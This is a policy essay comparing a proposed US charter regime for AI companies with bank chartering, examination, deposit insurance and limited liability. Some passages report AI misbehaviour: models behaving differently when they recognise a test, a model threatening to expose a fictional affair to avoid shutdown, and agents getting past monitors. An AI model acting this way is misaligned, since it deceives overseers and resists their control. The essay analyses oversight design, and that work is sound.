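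Jayapal's article adds protections for the public. Companies could not offer chatbots that build emotional dependence in children or push eating-disorder content at them. AI could not deny or delay access to healthcare, housing or public benefits, and companies could not use surveillance to set prices for individual customers.

A Monopoly Data Tax would fall on companies and executive pay associated with certain uses of data. The proceeds and civil penalties would fund AI Bonds, which are payments to Americans. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali 2026) includes a related surveillance data tax among options that would fall on model makers, platforms and data brokers, and it counts checking corporate power among the purposes of taxation.

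### Penalties

A company that broke its terms or endangered the public could lose its charter. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* describes this as essentially a corporate death penalty. Executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences.

The charter would add to existing law, and conduct that is already illegal would also violate the charter. A housing-discrimination case that today ends in damages could then put the company's whole business at risk. State attorneys general could enforce the federal terms, and states could pass stricter ones.

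### Whether Amazon is an AI company

Broadband Breakfast reports that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. The framework bars AI companies from owning banks, and on the widest reading, a bank that trains its own model to detect stolen cards is itself an AI company. The narrowest sensible reading covers only developers of general-purpose models.

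Senator Bernie Sanders' June bill to give the public half the shares in AI companies ran into the same difficulty. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) noted that the bill applied to data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services and advanced robotics as well as to firms such as OpenAI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone 1000 a month* (2026) listed Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell among the companies it would cover.

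Amazon, for example, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, would first have to choose between its data centres and its models. Its cloud division rents out computing power and offers AI models through a service called Bedrock, and the company also develops its own models, called Nova.

If Amazon kept its data centres and sold Nova, it would still have to work out what to do about Bedrock, where customers run other developers' models on Amazon's machines. A regulator could treat that as renting out computers or as operating AI systems. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, and the ban on cross-equity stakes might force it to sell its shares.

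The framework does not define "AI company", and the definition could determine whether Amazon has to sell only its AI laboratory or break itself up. If owners of AI infrastructure count as AI companies, Amazon's data centres need a charter. A chartered company may not own a retail business, so Amazon would have to separate its cloud division from its retail business even after selling Nova. If only model developers count, Amazon could sell Nova and keep the two together, and it might not need a charter at all. If it kept Nova instead, it would have to give up both the data centres and the retail business.

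An overseas company that posts its model online for anyone to download may do no business in the United States that a charter could control. American developers would then compete with a rival that doesn't have to follow the common rule.

### Reception

Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the framework. For generations, she said, banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have had to meet public terms before doing business, and "AI companies should be no different." She added that letting Big Tech regulate itself had already done Americans serious harm. Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, said the plan would punish companies that release dangerous products.

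The framework's breadth also fits the argument in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary now but will be incomplete, because AI depends on markets for data, cloud computing and search that Congress never regulated. The paper proposes a new expert agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection, which is much of what Jayapal's Authority would do.

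Neither Common Dreams nor Broadband Breakfast quotes an opponent in its coverage of the framework, but critics of other proposals have made arguments that apply here. Two weeks before the framework's release, Bolt (2026) warned in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly* that regulation risks cementing the dominance of the biggest firms. Jayapal's ownership rules are partly an attempt to break that dominance, but a start-up would still have to find a chief safety officer, fill three board seats and pay its charter fee, and a large company could meet those requirements more easily.

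Industry groups want a single set of national AI rules, whereas Jayapal would let every state go further than Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, made a stronger argument in March, when he responded to a White House plan by warning that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" might invite legal challenge. A charter requirement for every AI company, however harmless its product, seems open to that objection.

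In *Organized Money*, a podcast episode with Jayapal, Dayen (2026) also asks why the country needs new regulations if it doesn't enforce the laws it has. Jayapal's office answers that existing laws leave judges to work out case by case how they apply to AI, and that losing a charter is a more serious threat than a fine. That answer assumes the Authority would be more willing to act than existing agencies.

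President Trump and Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, and Johnson has called for voluntary commitments instead. The November elections helped Jayapal's side. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They also report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A proposal that combines a tax, union rights, competition law and weapons-style testing would fall under many of those jurisdictions.

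### Congress as the chartering authority

Khan's examples are precedents for requiring permission in advance, but not for requiring a vote in Congress. Agencies license drug makers and nuclear plants, and the Comptroller of the Currency charters national banks under criteria that Congress wrote beforehand. Jayapal's Authority would treat companies worth less than $1 billion in roughly this way. For larger companies, the framework returns to the older method of a vote in Congress.

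In the early United States, incorporating a bank usually required a legislature to pass a special act for that bank. Such charters easily became political favours. In 1799 Aaron Burr persuaded New York's legislature to charter a water company. The charter let the company use its spare capital for other purposes, and it opened a bank. In 1812 New York's governor suspended the legislature for nearly two months amid allegations that the promoters of another bank had bribed its members. In 1838 the state passed a general law that let anyone who met its conditions open a bank. Congress applied the same principle to national banks in 1863.

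A charter that Congress must renew every ten years is much closer to the charters of the First and Second Banks of the United States than to a modern national bank charter, which has no expiry date. Congress chartered the First Bank for 20 years in 1791, and its renewal failed in 1811 when the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. The Second Bank was chartered in 1816. Both houses passed its renewal in 1832, but President Andrew Jackson vetoed it.

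Constitutional law would make the process slow. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Each large developer would need its own statute, and 41 senators could block it with a filibuster. If a hundred companies were above the threshold, Congress would have to pass an average of ten renewals a year. If a charter expired whenever Congress failed to act, a company could meet every safety condition and still have to close.

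A vote has some advantages. Elected politicians would have to answer for letting a trillion-dollar company operate, and a president who disliked a developer could not quietly tell an agency to refuse it, though he could still veto its charter.

The more serious problem is that special charters can undermine a uniform mandate. Jayapal describes the terms as mandatory, but one Congress cannot bind the next, so an act that charters a single company can exempt it from a condition that still binds its rivals. A developer with friends in both parties might find it cheaper to lobby for a weaker testing clause than to pass the tests. If the Authority made every decision under published criteria, such bargains would be harder to strike, and Congress could still overturn a decision by passing a law.

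## How a bank charter works and what supervision adds

The founders of a national bank typically spend a year or two obtaining a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury. Examiners then supervise the bank for as long as it exists. AI developers have begun to imitate this ongoing supervision voluntarily.

### From application to opening day

The founders of a national bank normally meet OCC staff before applying for a charter. They then submit a business plan, with about three years of financial projections, that explains which customers the bank will serve, where its deposits will come from and how it will make a profit. The OCC judges whether the plan is realistic and whether the founders can raise enough capital for it. Capital is the owners' own money in the bank, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer lose anything. A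 plan to lend to speculative property developers therefore needs more capital than a plan to lend to homeowners. The founders apply separately to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) for deposit insurance.

The founders must also pass a review. Each proposed director and senior manager submits a personal history and a financial statement, and the OCC runs background checks. It looks for relevant experience as well as honesty, so a respected surgeon might be accepted as a director but not as chief lending officer.

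If the OCC is satisfied, it grants preliminary approval, usually with conditions. The founders then have 12 months to raise the capital and 18 months to open. Before the bank opens, examiners visit to check that the staff, computer systems and written policies are in place. Some conditions continue after opening. A common one bars the bank from departing significantly from its business plan without the OCC's agreement. A farm lender, for example, would need that agreement to become a cryptocurrency business.

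The OCC can enforce a written condition against a bank that has broken no other rule, and it can act before anyone has suffered harm. Freshfields' *Chartering a New Path Toward Banking* (2025) lists Anchorage Digital Bank among the crypto companies that won full or conditional approval after the OCC loosened its reading of the law in January 2021. In April 2022 the OCC issued a public order against Anchorage because its controls against money laundering were inadequate, without having to show that anyone had laundered money there.

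Regulators also review buyers of existing banks, because an approved owner could otherwise sell to someone the OCC would have turned away. Under the Change in Bank Control Act of 1978, anyone who wants to acquire 25 percent of a bank's voting shares must give the regulator 60 days' notice, and a 10 percent stake can trigger the same review. The regulator may block the purchase if it doubts the buyer's finances, competence or integrity.

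A regulator could review purchases of an AI developer's shares in much the same way. But a developer can also copy its most dangerous asset, a model's weights, to another company without selling any shares, so a licence would have to require permission for that as well.

The business plan is harder to adapt because a developer, unlike a bank planning to offer mortgages, can't list its product's abilities until it has trained the model. License conditions could instead depend on events. A developer with permission to sell a chatbot might have to return to the agency before letting the model run its own research, or as soon as tests showed that the model could help someone build a weapon.

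### Fewer new banks

Zaring (2025), in *Skinny Charters*, presumes that licences often serve a public purpose but can be abused. To see how the OCC uses its chartering power, he ran plagiarism-detection software on its recent charter decisions and found closely similar passages. He takes this as some evidence that officials follow precedent, as judges do. The similarity might also mean only that officials work from a template. Either way, an agency licensing frontier AI developers would start with no precedents, and with perhaps ten applicants it would need years to build up any.

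In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, investors founded more than 100 banks in a typical year, but after 2010 they founded almost none. The Bank of Bird-in-Hand, which opened in Pennsylvania in December 2013, was the first new American bank in about three years. The FDIC had made entry harder in 2009 by requiring new banks to hold extra capital and accept more frequent examinations for seven years instead of three. It restored the three-year period in 2016.

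Low interest rates are a rival explanation for the drop in new banks. A bank's income comes largely from the gap between what it earns on loans and what it pays on deposits. When rates are near zero, it earns less on loans but can't easily cut deposit rates below zero, so the gap shrinks and a new bank may never make a profit. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014), two Federal Reserve economists, estimated how economic conditions had affected the formation of new banks since 1976. They concluded that at least 75 percent of the drop would have happened without any change in regulation.

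Low rates may not explain so much of the collapse in new banks. The Federal Reserve had also cut its main rate to 1 percent in 2003, and investors kept founding banks. New banks stayed rare even after the rate passed 5 percent in 2023. Neither comparison isolates the effect of rates, because the economy was growing in 2003 and small banks faced much higher technology costs by 2023. Regulation probably caused less than half of the original collapse, but it may have done more to prevent a recovery.

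Companies that can't get or don't want a charter may do similar business without one. Walmart withdrew its application for a type of bank in 2007 after fierce opposition from the banking industry. Zaring reports that it now has financial service counters in half its stores, and argues that nonbanks have taken over much of what was once core banking business. Other companies seek a narrower licence. Freshfields counted at least seven financial technology, crypto and payments companies that applied in 2025 for a national trust charter, whose holders generally do not take deposits.

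How easily a company gets into banking can also depend on who is president. In 2020, the FDIC approved two applications for industrial banks, which commercial companies can own. Only one application succeeded between 2021 and 2025. General Motors withdrew its application under President Biden and filed again after President Trump returned to office.

A demanding AI licence would push investment towards companies just below the threshold and products outside the definition. It might also keep new frontier developers from entering the market. American banking has thousands of firms and can survive a decade without new ones, but an AI market with five developers could easily shrink to three. A legislature that mainly wanted restraint might accept this because fewer developers would be racing each other, but the remaining developers would have even more power.

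### Examiners, ratings and private warnings

Once a bank opens, it comes under prudential supervision, which is continuous official oversight of a firm's safety, using confidential information and discretionary orders. Supervision differs from enforcing rules. For example, no rule forbids a bank to put most of its customers' money into 30-year government bonds, but an examiner can object that a rise in interest rates would ruin the bank. The law lets regulators act against any "unsafe or unsound" practice, a phrase Congress never defined. Supervisors can therefore respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, though a bank can't always know in advance what they will object to.

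Federal law requires a full on-site examination every year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. Examiners read loan files, question managers and check the bank's figures against its records. The largest banks have resident examiners, who work there all year. The Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks alongside the OCC, also conducts "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners ask several large banks the same questions and compare the answers.

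The examiners then rate the bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six components, known by their initials as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give the bank an overall rating on the same scale. It isn't an average of the six, so one serious weakness can lower the overall rating of a bank that is otherwise strong. A poor rating can raise the bank's insurance premiums and block its plans to buy other banks. The ratings are secret because news of a poor one could lead depositors to withdraw their money, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing when supervisors are too lenient.

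When examiners find a weakness, they usually start with a private letter. The Federal Reserve calls less serious findings "matters requiring attention" and more serious ones "matters requiring immediate attention". If the bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can ask its board to sign a memorandum of understanding, which is also private. The next step is a formal written agreement or a cease-and-desist order, which regulators must generally publish. They can fine a bank that violates one, and in extreme cases they can remove bankers from the industry or close the bank. Most problems don't get that far, partly because banks know what may follow if they ignore a private letter.

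### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and the start-ups drew down their deposits to pay their bills. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later. It mainly blamed the bank's managers and board, but said that its supervisors had also failed to act forcefully enough. They had issued 54 findings since 2019, and 31 were still open when the bank failed. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* puts this at about three times the number at similar banks. Twelve of the 31 were classed as requiring immediate attention.

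The ratings were slow to reflect these problems. From 2017 to 2021, supervisors rated the bank 2, or satisfactory, overall and 1 for liquidity, its ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it. In November 2021 a new team found that the bank managed its liquidity poorly. The team also considered downgrading the parent company's governance rating, but officials decided the evidence was too thin because the previous team had rated the company satisfactory only months earlier.

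The downgrade came in August 2022. Supervisors normally follow a downgrade that severe with a memorandum of understanding, and they began to write one. On 1 December they warned senior officials that liquidity was the bank's greatest weakness in a recession and that customers had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. The memorandum was still a draft when the bank failed in March. In the 16 months after the liquidity findings, supervisors had issued only letters and ratings.

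Staff told the reviewers that their superiors had pressed them to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. The Federal Reserve thought this pressure had contributed, though it found the effect difficult to judge. It was also short of staff. Between 2016 and 2022, its supervisory staff shrank by 3 percent while the assets of American banks grew by 37 percent. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, but the Federal Reserve moved it to the more intensive programme for large banks only when it passed $100 billion in assets, and had to build the new team after the move.

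Another possible explanation is that examiners paid too little attention to interest-rate risk. About half of the 31 findings concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers. Only one concerned how the bank modelled the effect of interest rates, and examiners opened it less than four months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance requiring examiners to weigh future risks as well as a bank's current financial figures.

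Banking regulators have since made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators in October 2026 to scrap these policies, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. Supporters of the change say examiners should spend less time on procedure and more on the risks that cause banks to fail. Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners wrote too many minor findings and did too little about the major ones.

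An AI licensing law could reduce this kind of delay by setting a deadline. If a developer had not fixed a serious problem within, say, 90 days, the agency would automatically issue a formal order unless a named official explained in writing why it should not. Intensive supervision would also have to begin before a developer reached the threshold, because a company can train a much larger model faster than an agency can hire a team.

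### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

One famous failure is weak evidence about supervision in general. Comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks doesn't help much either, because supervisors spend the most time on the riskiest banks, which makes supervision appear to cause their problems. To isolate its effect, economists have looked for cases where the amount or strictness of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' risk.

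*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how state and federal examiners treat the same banks. Many state-chartered banks have a state examiner one year and a federal examiner the next, on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both within a short time. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported higher capital ratios under federal examiners. They reported more bad loans too, presumably because the stricter examiners made them admit to losses. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, though those states may have differed in other ways.

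A second case comes from the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. In 1983 the office that supervised savings institutions in Texas and four other states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and examinations fell sharply. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, compared these institutions with those elsewhere and found that they took more risk and grew faster after the move.

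These studies support the idea that examiners restrain banks, at least when the examiners are strict and turn up. They don't show how well supervision would work in an industry without a long record of failures for officials to learn from. AI examiners would often be learning at the same time as the developer, without the century of experience that helps loan examiners recognize a bad loan.

### What an examiner would inspect at an AI developer

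The six CAMELS components offer a rough starting list.

| Component | Question for a bank | Nearest question for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Can the owners' money absorb the losses? | Do the safeguards keep pace with the risks? |
| Asset quality | Will the borrowers repay? | What can the models do, and how often do they act outside their instructions? |
| Management | Do the board and managers find and fix problems? | Who can delay a release, and has anyone ever done it? |
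| Earnings | Can the bank survive a bad year? | Does the company need a quick release to pay its bills? |
| Liquidity | Can it pay everyone who asks tomorrow? | How fast can it shut down its agents or withdraw a model? |
| Sensitivity to market risk | What would a jump in interest rates do? | Would the safeguards still work if the next model were much more capable? |

The management question needs the least adaptation for AI developers. An examiner could pick ten entries from a developer's incident log, ask who knew about each one and when, and check whether anything changed afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also calls for rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. Horizontal examinations, which compare the same practice across companies, would be useful too. If four developers restrict which employees can copy model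 weights and a fifth doesn't, the examiner can ask the fifth why.

Capital is the hardest component to translate to AI. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. Under the standard American weights, an ordinary business loan counts in full and a sound home mortgage counts for half. A bank with $100 million of each has $150 million of risk-weighted assets. At a minimum ratio of 8 percent, it needs $12 million of capital. If it replaces the mortgages with business loans, it needs $16 million. Required capital rises with the risk of the bank's assets, and an outsider can check the calculation.

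Money an AI developer sets aside might compensate victims, but it would not make a model safer. An agency could instead require developers to devote a minimum share of computing power or staff time to safety work. That share would be easy to measure, but developers could easily evade the requirement by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety work.

A closer equivalent would require a developer's safeguards to become more reliable as the amount of risky activity grows. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and attempt something harmful in one task per million, or ten times a day. If the monitoring system stops 99 percent of these attempts, one gets through about every ten days. If the company then runs ten times as many tasks, the system has to stop 99.9 percent to keep the danger at the same level. A licence could require the company to demonstrate the higher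 rate before it expanded.

The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, and they may not be. A method that gets a model past the monitor once could work a hundred times in a row, much as many American mortgages went bad together before the 2008 crisis. Nobody can measure a rate of one attempt in a million very accurately either, especially if the most serious attempts are the best hidden. The ratio offers limited assurance even in banking, where supervisors still rated Silicon Valley Bank's capital satisfactory in August 2022, the year before it failed.

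### Embedded evaluators and resident examiners

Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access to its safety practices (Nolan, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (Prothom Alo, *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*). Anthropic compares the arrangement with the resident examiners inside large banks (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026), but admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

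Anthropic's first embedded team comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes six people with company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Clubic explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

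OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Assessors face tighter limits than at Anthropic. One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee not on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A safety researcher told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

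OpenAI replied that no standards for such programmes exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

A national bank couldn't negotiate terms like these. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and it lets the bank give them privileged documents without losing the privilege in a later lawsuit. Bank supervision also has more staff. Jacob Krell, a director at a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with the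 documents. Silicon Valley Bank had 15 full-time supervisors in its last months, but they still acted too late.

The evaluators' independence depends partly on who chooses and pays them. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI select their own reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth.

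Industry funding does not necessarily make an examiner lenient. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a rating. A bank can, however, try to switch from a national charter to a state one, which gives it some choice of supervisor. AI developers would not have that choice if a single federal agency issued the licences, assigned the evaluators and collected the fees.

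Employees also need to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Federal law protects bank employees who give regulators information about possible violations, and a licence could give AI workers the same protection.

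Unlike bank examiners, the evaluators at Anthropic can publish their findings. Anthropic can require METR to redact narrow categories of information but cannot veto its findings, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about automating AI research and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

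The evaluators' only power is to publish their findings. METR could not order Anthropic to redo its analysis or postpone a model, whereas a bank examiner with the same doubts could write a finding and eventually seek an order. The companies can also end or narrow the programmes whenever they choose, including when an evaluator has serious problems to report. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators a principle of federal legislation, together with required risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supports much of this but raises the worry that testing and auditing would lack enforcement.

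A licence could make evaluations enforceable by requiring developers to give evaluators access and letting the agency turn their findings into orders. Copying the secrecy of bank supervision would be a mistake. Bank ratings are secret mainly to prevent runs, but a bad safety rating wouldn't make an AI model more dangerous. Details of a security hole or a recipe for a toxin should stay confidential, but the public could safely learn that a company had ignored a warning for six months.

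### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a loan file doesn't change when a bank examiner opens it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI demonstrated how awareness of evaluation affects models' behaviour. If a dangerous model behaves well only during tests, a supervisor who relies on those tests could approve it.

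Tests can also raise false alarms. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute criticised tests designed to detect hidden misbehaviour, because many relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Researchers had closed off its other options until it did something like this. The result shows what the model could do under pressure, but it would be weak grounds for revoking a company's licence.

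Regulators have already dealt with a product that could detect when it was being tested. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found that Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Software in the cars detected the official test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after American regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

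The researchers found the problem by measuring the cars in ordinary use, and the regulators learned the truth by questioning the company while they could still refuse permission. An AI examiner could do both. He could study how a model behaves when the developer's own engineers use it for real work, and read the training records to see whether the company had accidentally rewarded deceit. He could also ask employees which test results worried them and check whether anyone had switched off the monitoring to save money. Apollo does some of this at OpenAI, where its work covers training and internal use as well as formal tests.

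Volkswagen's engineers knew about the software, but a developer may not know what its model is hiding. In that case, the company's records will contain the same mistake as the examiner's tests. The records can also be too large for people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They reported that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

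Inspecting the company therefore works well against careless or dishonest developers, but only partly against a model that deceives its own developer. Examiners would do better to address that danger by concentrating on safeguards that work even if the model is deceptive, such as cutting off the model's internet access or requiring a person to approve certain actions. They can check a shutdown procedure by telling the company to use it.

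## Deposit insurance and who pays for a catastrophe

Examiners cannot prevent every bank failure, so banking law also sets out in advance who pays when a bank fails. Ordinary American depositors have had deposit insurance since 1934. Banks pay premiums for this public guarantee and must meet conditions to receive it. AI developers have no such guarantee, so a legislature that wants to impose similar conditions on them has to decide what they would get in exchange. It also has to decide whether money could repair the damage they might do.

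### The bargain behind a bank account

A bank lends out most of its customers' money for years at a time but promises to return it on demand. If enough customers fear that the bank will fail, the others have good reason to withdraw too, and even a sound bank can run out of cash. Deposit insurance removes that reason. The FDIC generally guarantees up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so someone with $20,000 in a savings account doesn't need to withdraw it when they hear a rumour that the bank is failing.

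Under the U.S. Code, at 12 U.S.C. 1816, the FDIC must consider seven factors before it insures a bank:

- its financial history and condition
- whether it has enough capital
- its prospects of making a profit
- the character and fitness of its managers
- the risk it poses to the insurance fund
- the convenience and needs of the community it will serve
- whether its corporate powers fit the purposes of the deposit insurance law.

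Most of these protect the fund from banks that are likely to fail. The community's needs are a separate matter, since a safe bank could still refuse to lend to half the town.

An insured bank must also follow capital rules and limits on its business for as long as it operates. A state-chartered bank, for example, generally can't put its own money into activities forbidden to national banks unless the FDIC agrees that this wouldn't endanger the deposit insurance fund. A bank that is short of capital can't take deposits through brokers, who could otherwise keep sending it insured money no matter how badly it was run.

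In the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, Congress gave banks a continuing duty to serve their communities. Many banks had been taking deposits from poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods while refusing to lend there. The act requires regulators to assess how well each insured bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including the poorer parts, as far as safe banking allows. Senator William Proxmire, who sponsored it, argued that a bank charter was a valuable public grant and that the public could fairly ask for something in return. Regulators publish each bank's rating. They can't fine a bank for a bad rating, but they must consider its record when it applies to open a branch or merge. A bad rating therefore matters less to a bank with no plans to expand, and nearly all banks are rated satisfactory or better.

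The act doesn't apply to mortgage companies that take no deposits, although they now make more than half of American home loans. When a legislature imposes a duty in return for a benefit, a firm can escape the duty by doing without the benefit. A safety rule for frontier AI would be of little use if the most reckless developer could opt out.

### Moral hazard and the flat premium

Deposit insurance creates moral hazard, which is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose a bank has $10 million from its owners and $90 million in insured deposits. It can make an investment with an even chance of gaining $30 million or losing $40 million. The investment loses $5 million on average, but the owners still have reason to make it. They gain $30 million if it succeeds and lose only their $10 million if it fails, for an average gain of $10 million. The FDIC covers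 the other $30 million of a loss, which costs it $15 million on average. Because their money is insured, depositors have no reason to check how the bank invests it, as they would if they could lose it.

A flat premium makes this worse because a risky bank pays no more than a careful one. If the owners had to pay the FDIC an extra $15 million of their own money for making the investment, they would expect to lose $5 million and would turn it down.

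The FDIC charged all banks the same rate until 1993. Savings institutions paid flat premiums to a separate insurer, and in the 1980s many that were already insolvent went on collecting insured deposits and making high-risk investments, because their owners had no equity left to lose. The clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress ordered the FDIC to charge according to risk.

Risk-based pricing of deposit insurance didn't work smoothly. From 1996 to 2006, more than 90 percent of banks paid no premium because the insurance fund had reached its target and the law stopped the FDIC from charging banks that looked healthy. The fund fell below zero in 2009, and the FDIC had to collect three years' premiums in advance.

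### What an AI developer receives

Government contracts might justify similar conditions on developers. In 2025 the Defense Department agreed to pay Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. The department can attach terms to that money, but a developer could refuse the contract and keep its model. The sum is also tiny for Anthropic, which could be worth as much as $1.6 trillion, according to Marketplace's *Why have IPOs gotten so huge?* (2026).

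Investors may also expect a rescue. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected all its depositors, including those with balances far above the insured limit. Lenders to a very large AI company might hope for similar treatment. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning failed developers into national laboratories, which would not necessarily save their shareholders. Charging developers for an expected rescue would have the drawback of making the rescue look more like a promise.

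Protection from state law would be a clearer benefit. The House discussion draft that Hendrix describes would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, while leaving general laws in force. Congress could ask for safety duties in return for that protection. Jayapal's charter would leave state laws in force, so a developer would accept its conditions and get only permission to operate.

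A state doesn't have to subsidise surgeons before it licenses them, so permission to operate may be enough to justify conditions on an AI developer. But it is harder for a developer to call a condition unfair if the public already carries part of its risk, and some people argue that the public does so through limited liability.

### Limited liability and harms too large to pay for

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Victims can claim everything the company owns, but they can't pursue its shareholders for any remaining damages.

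An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams bases a case for licensing on this rule. Its author treats limited liability as a privilege that the state grants on the premise that someone insures against, regulates or otherwise compensates for the harm companies do. After an explosion at a chemical plant, victims can turn to the company's insurance or a compensation fund. Such remedies assume that money can make up for the harm. The author argues that this assumption fails when the harm is catastrophic, so the public needs control beforehand.

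The article called for Congress to postpone Anthropic's share offering until developers were required to have a federal licence to sell shares to the public. The licence would require insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". Congress didn't act in time, and Marketplace reported on 18 November that Anthropic would go public the next day.

Limited liability alone is a poor reason to require a licence, since every company has it and nobody proposes a federal licence for bakeries. The argument about size is stronger. A bakery's worst accident is probably a fire, and its assets and insurance would cover most of the damage, so limited liability costs the neighbours very little. If a company could do damage worth many times its own value, limited liability would leave strangers with most of the loss.

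American law has adjusted limited liability for a risky business before. From 1863 until the 1930s, shareholders in a failed national bank could be made to pay a second time, up to the face value of their shares, to help cover its debts. Congress phased out this double liability after it introduced deposit insurance. The Common Dreams article expects AI developers' shares to end up in the pension and index funds of tens of millions of households. If so, reviving double liability for these companies would be difficult, because few politicians would make those households pay after a disaster.

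### A precaution the company won't buy

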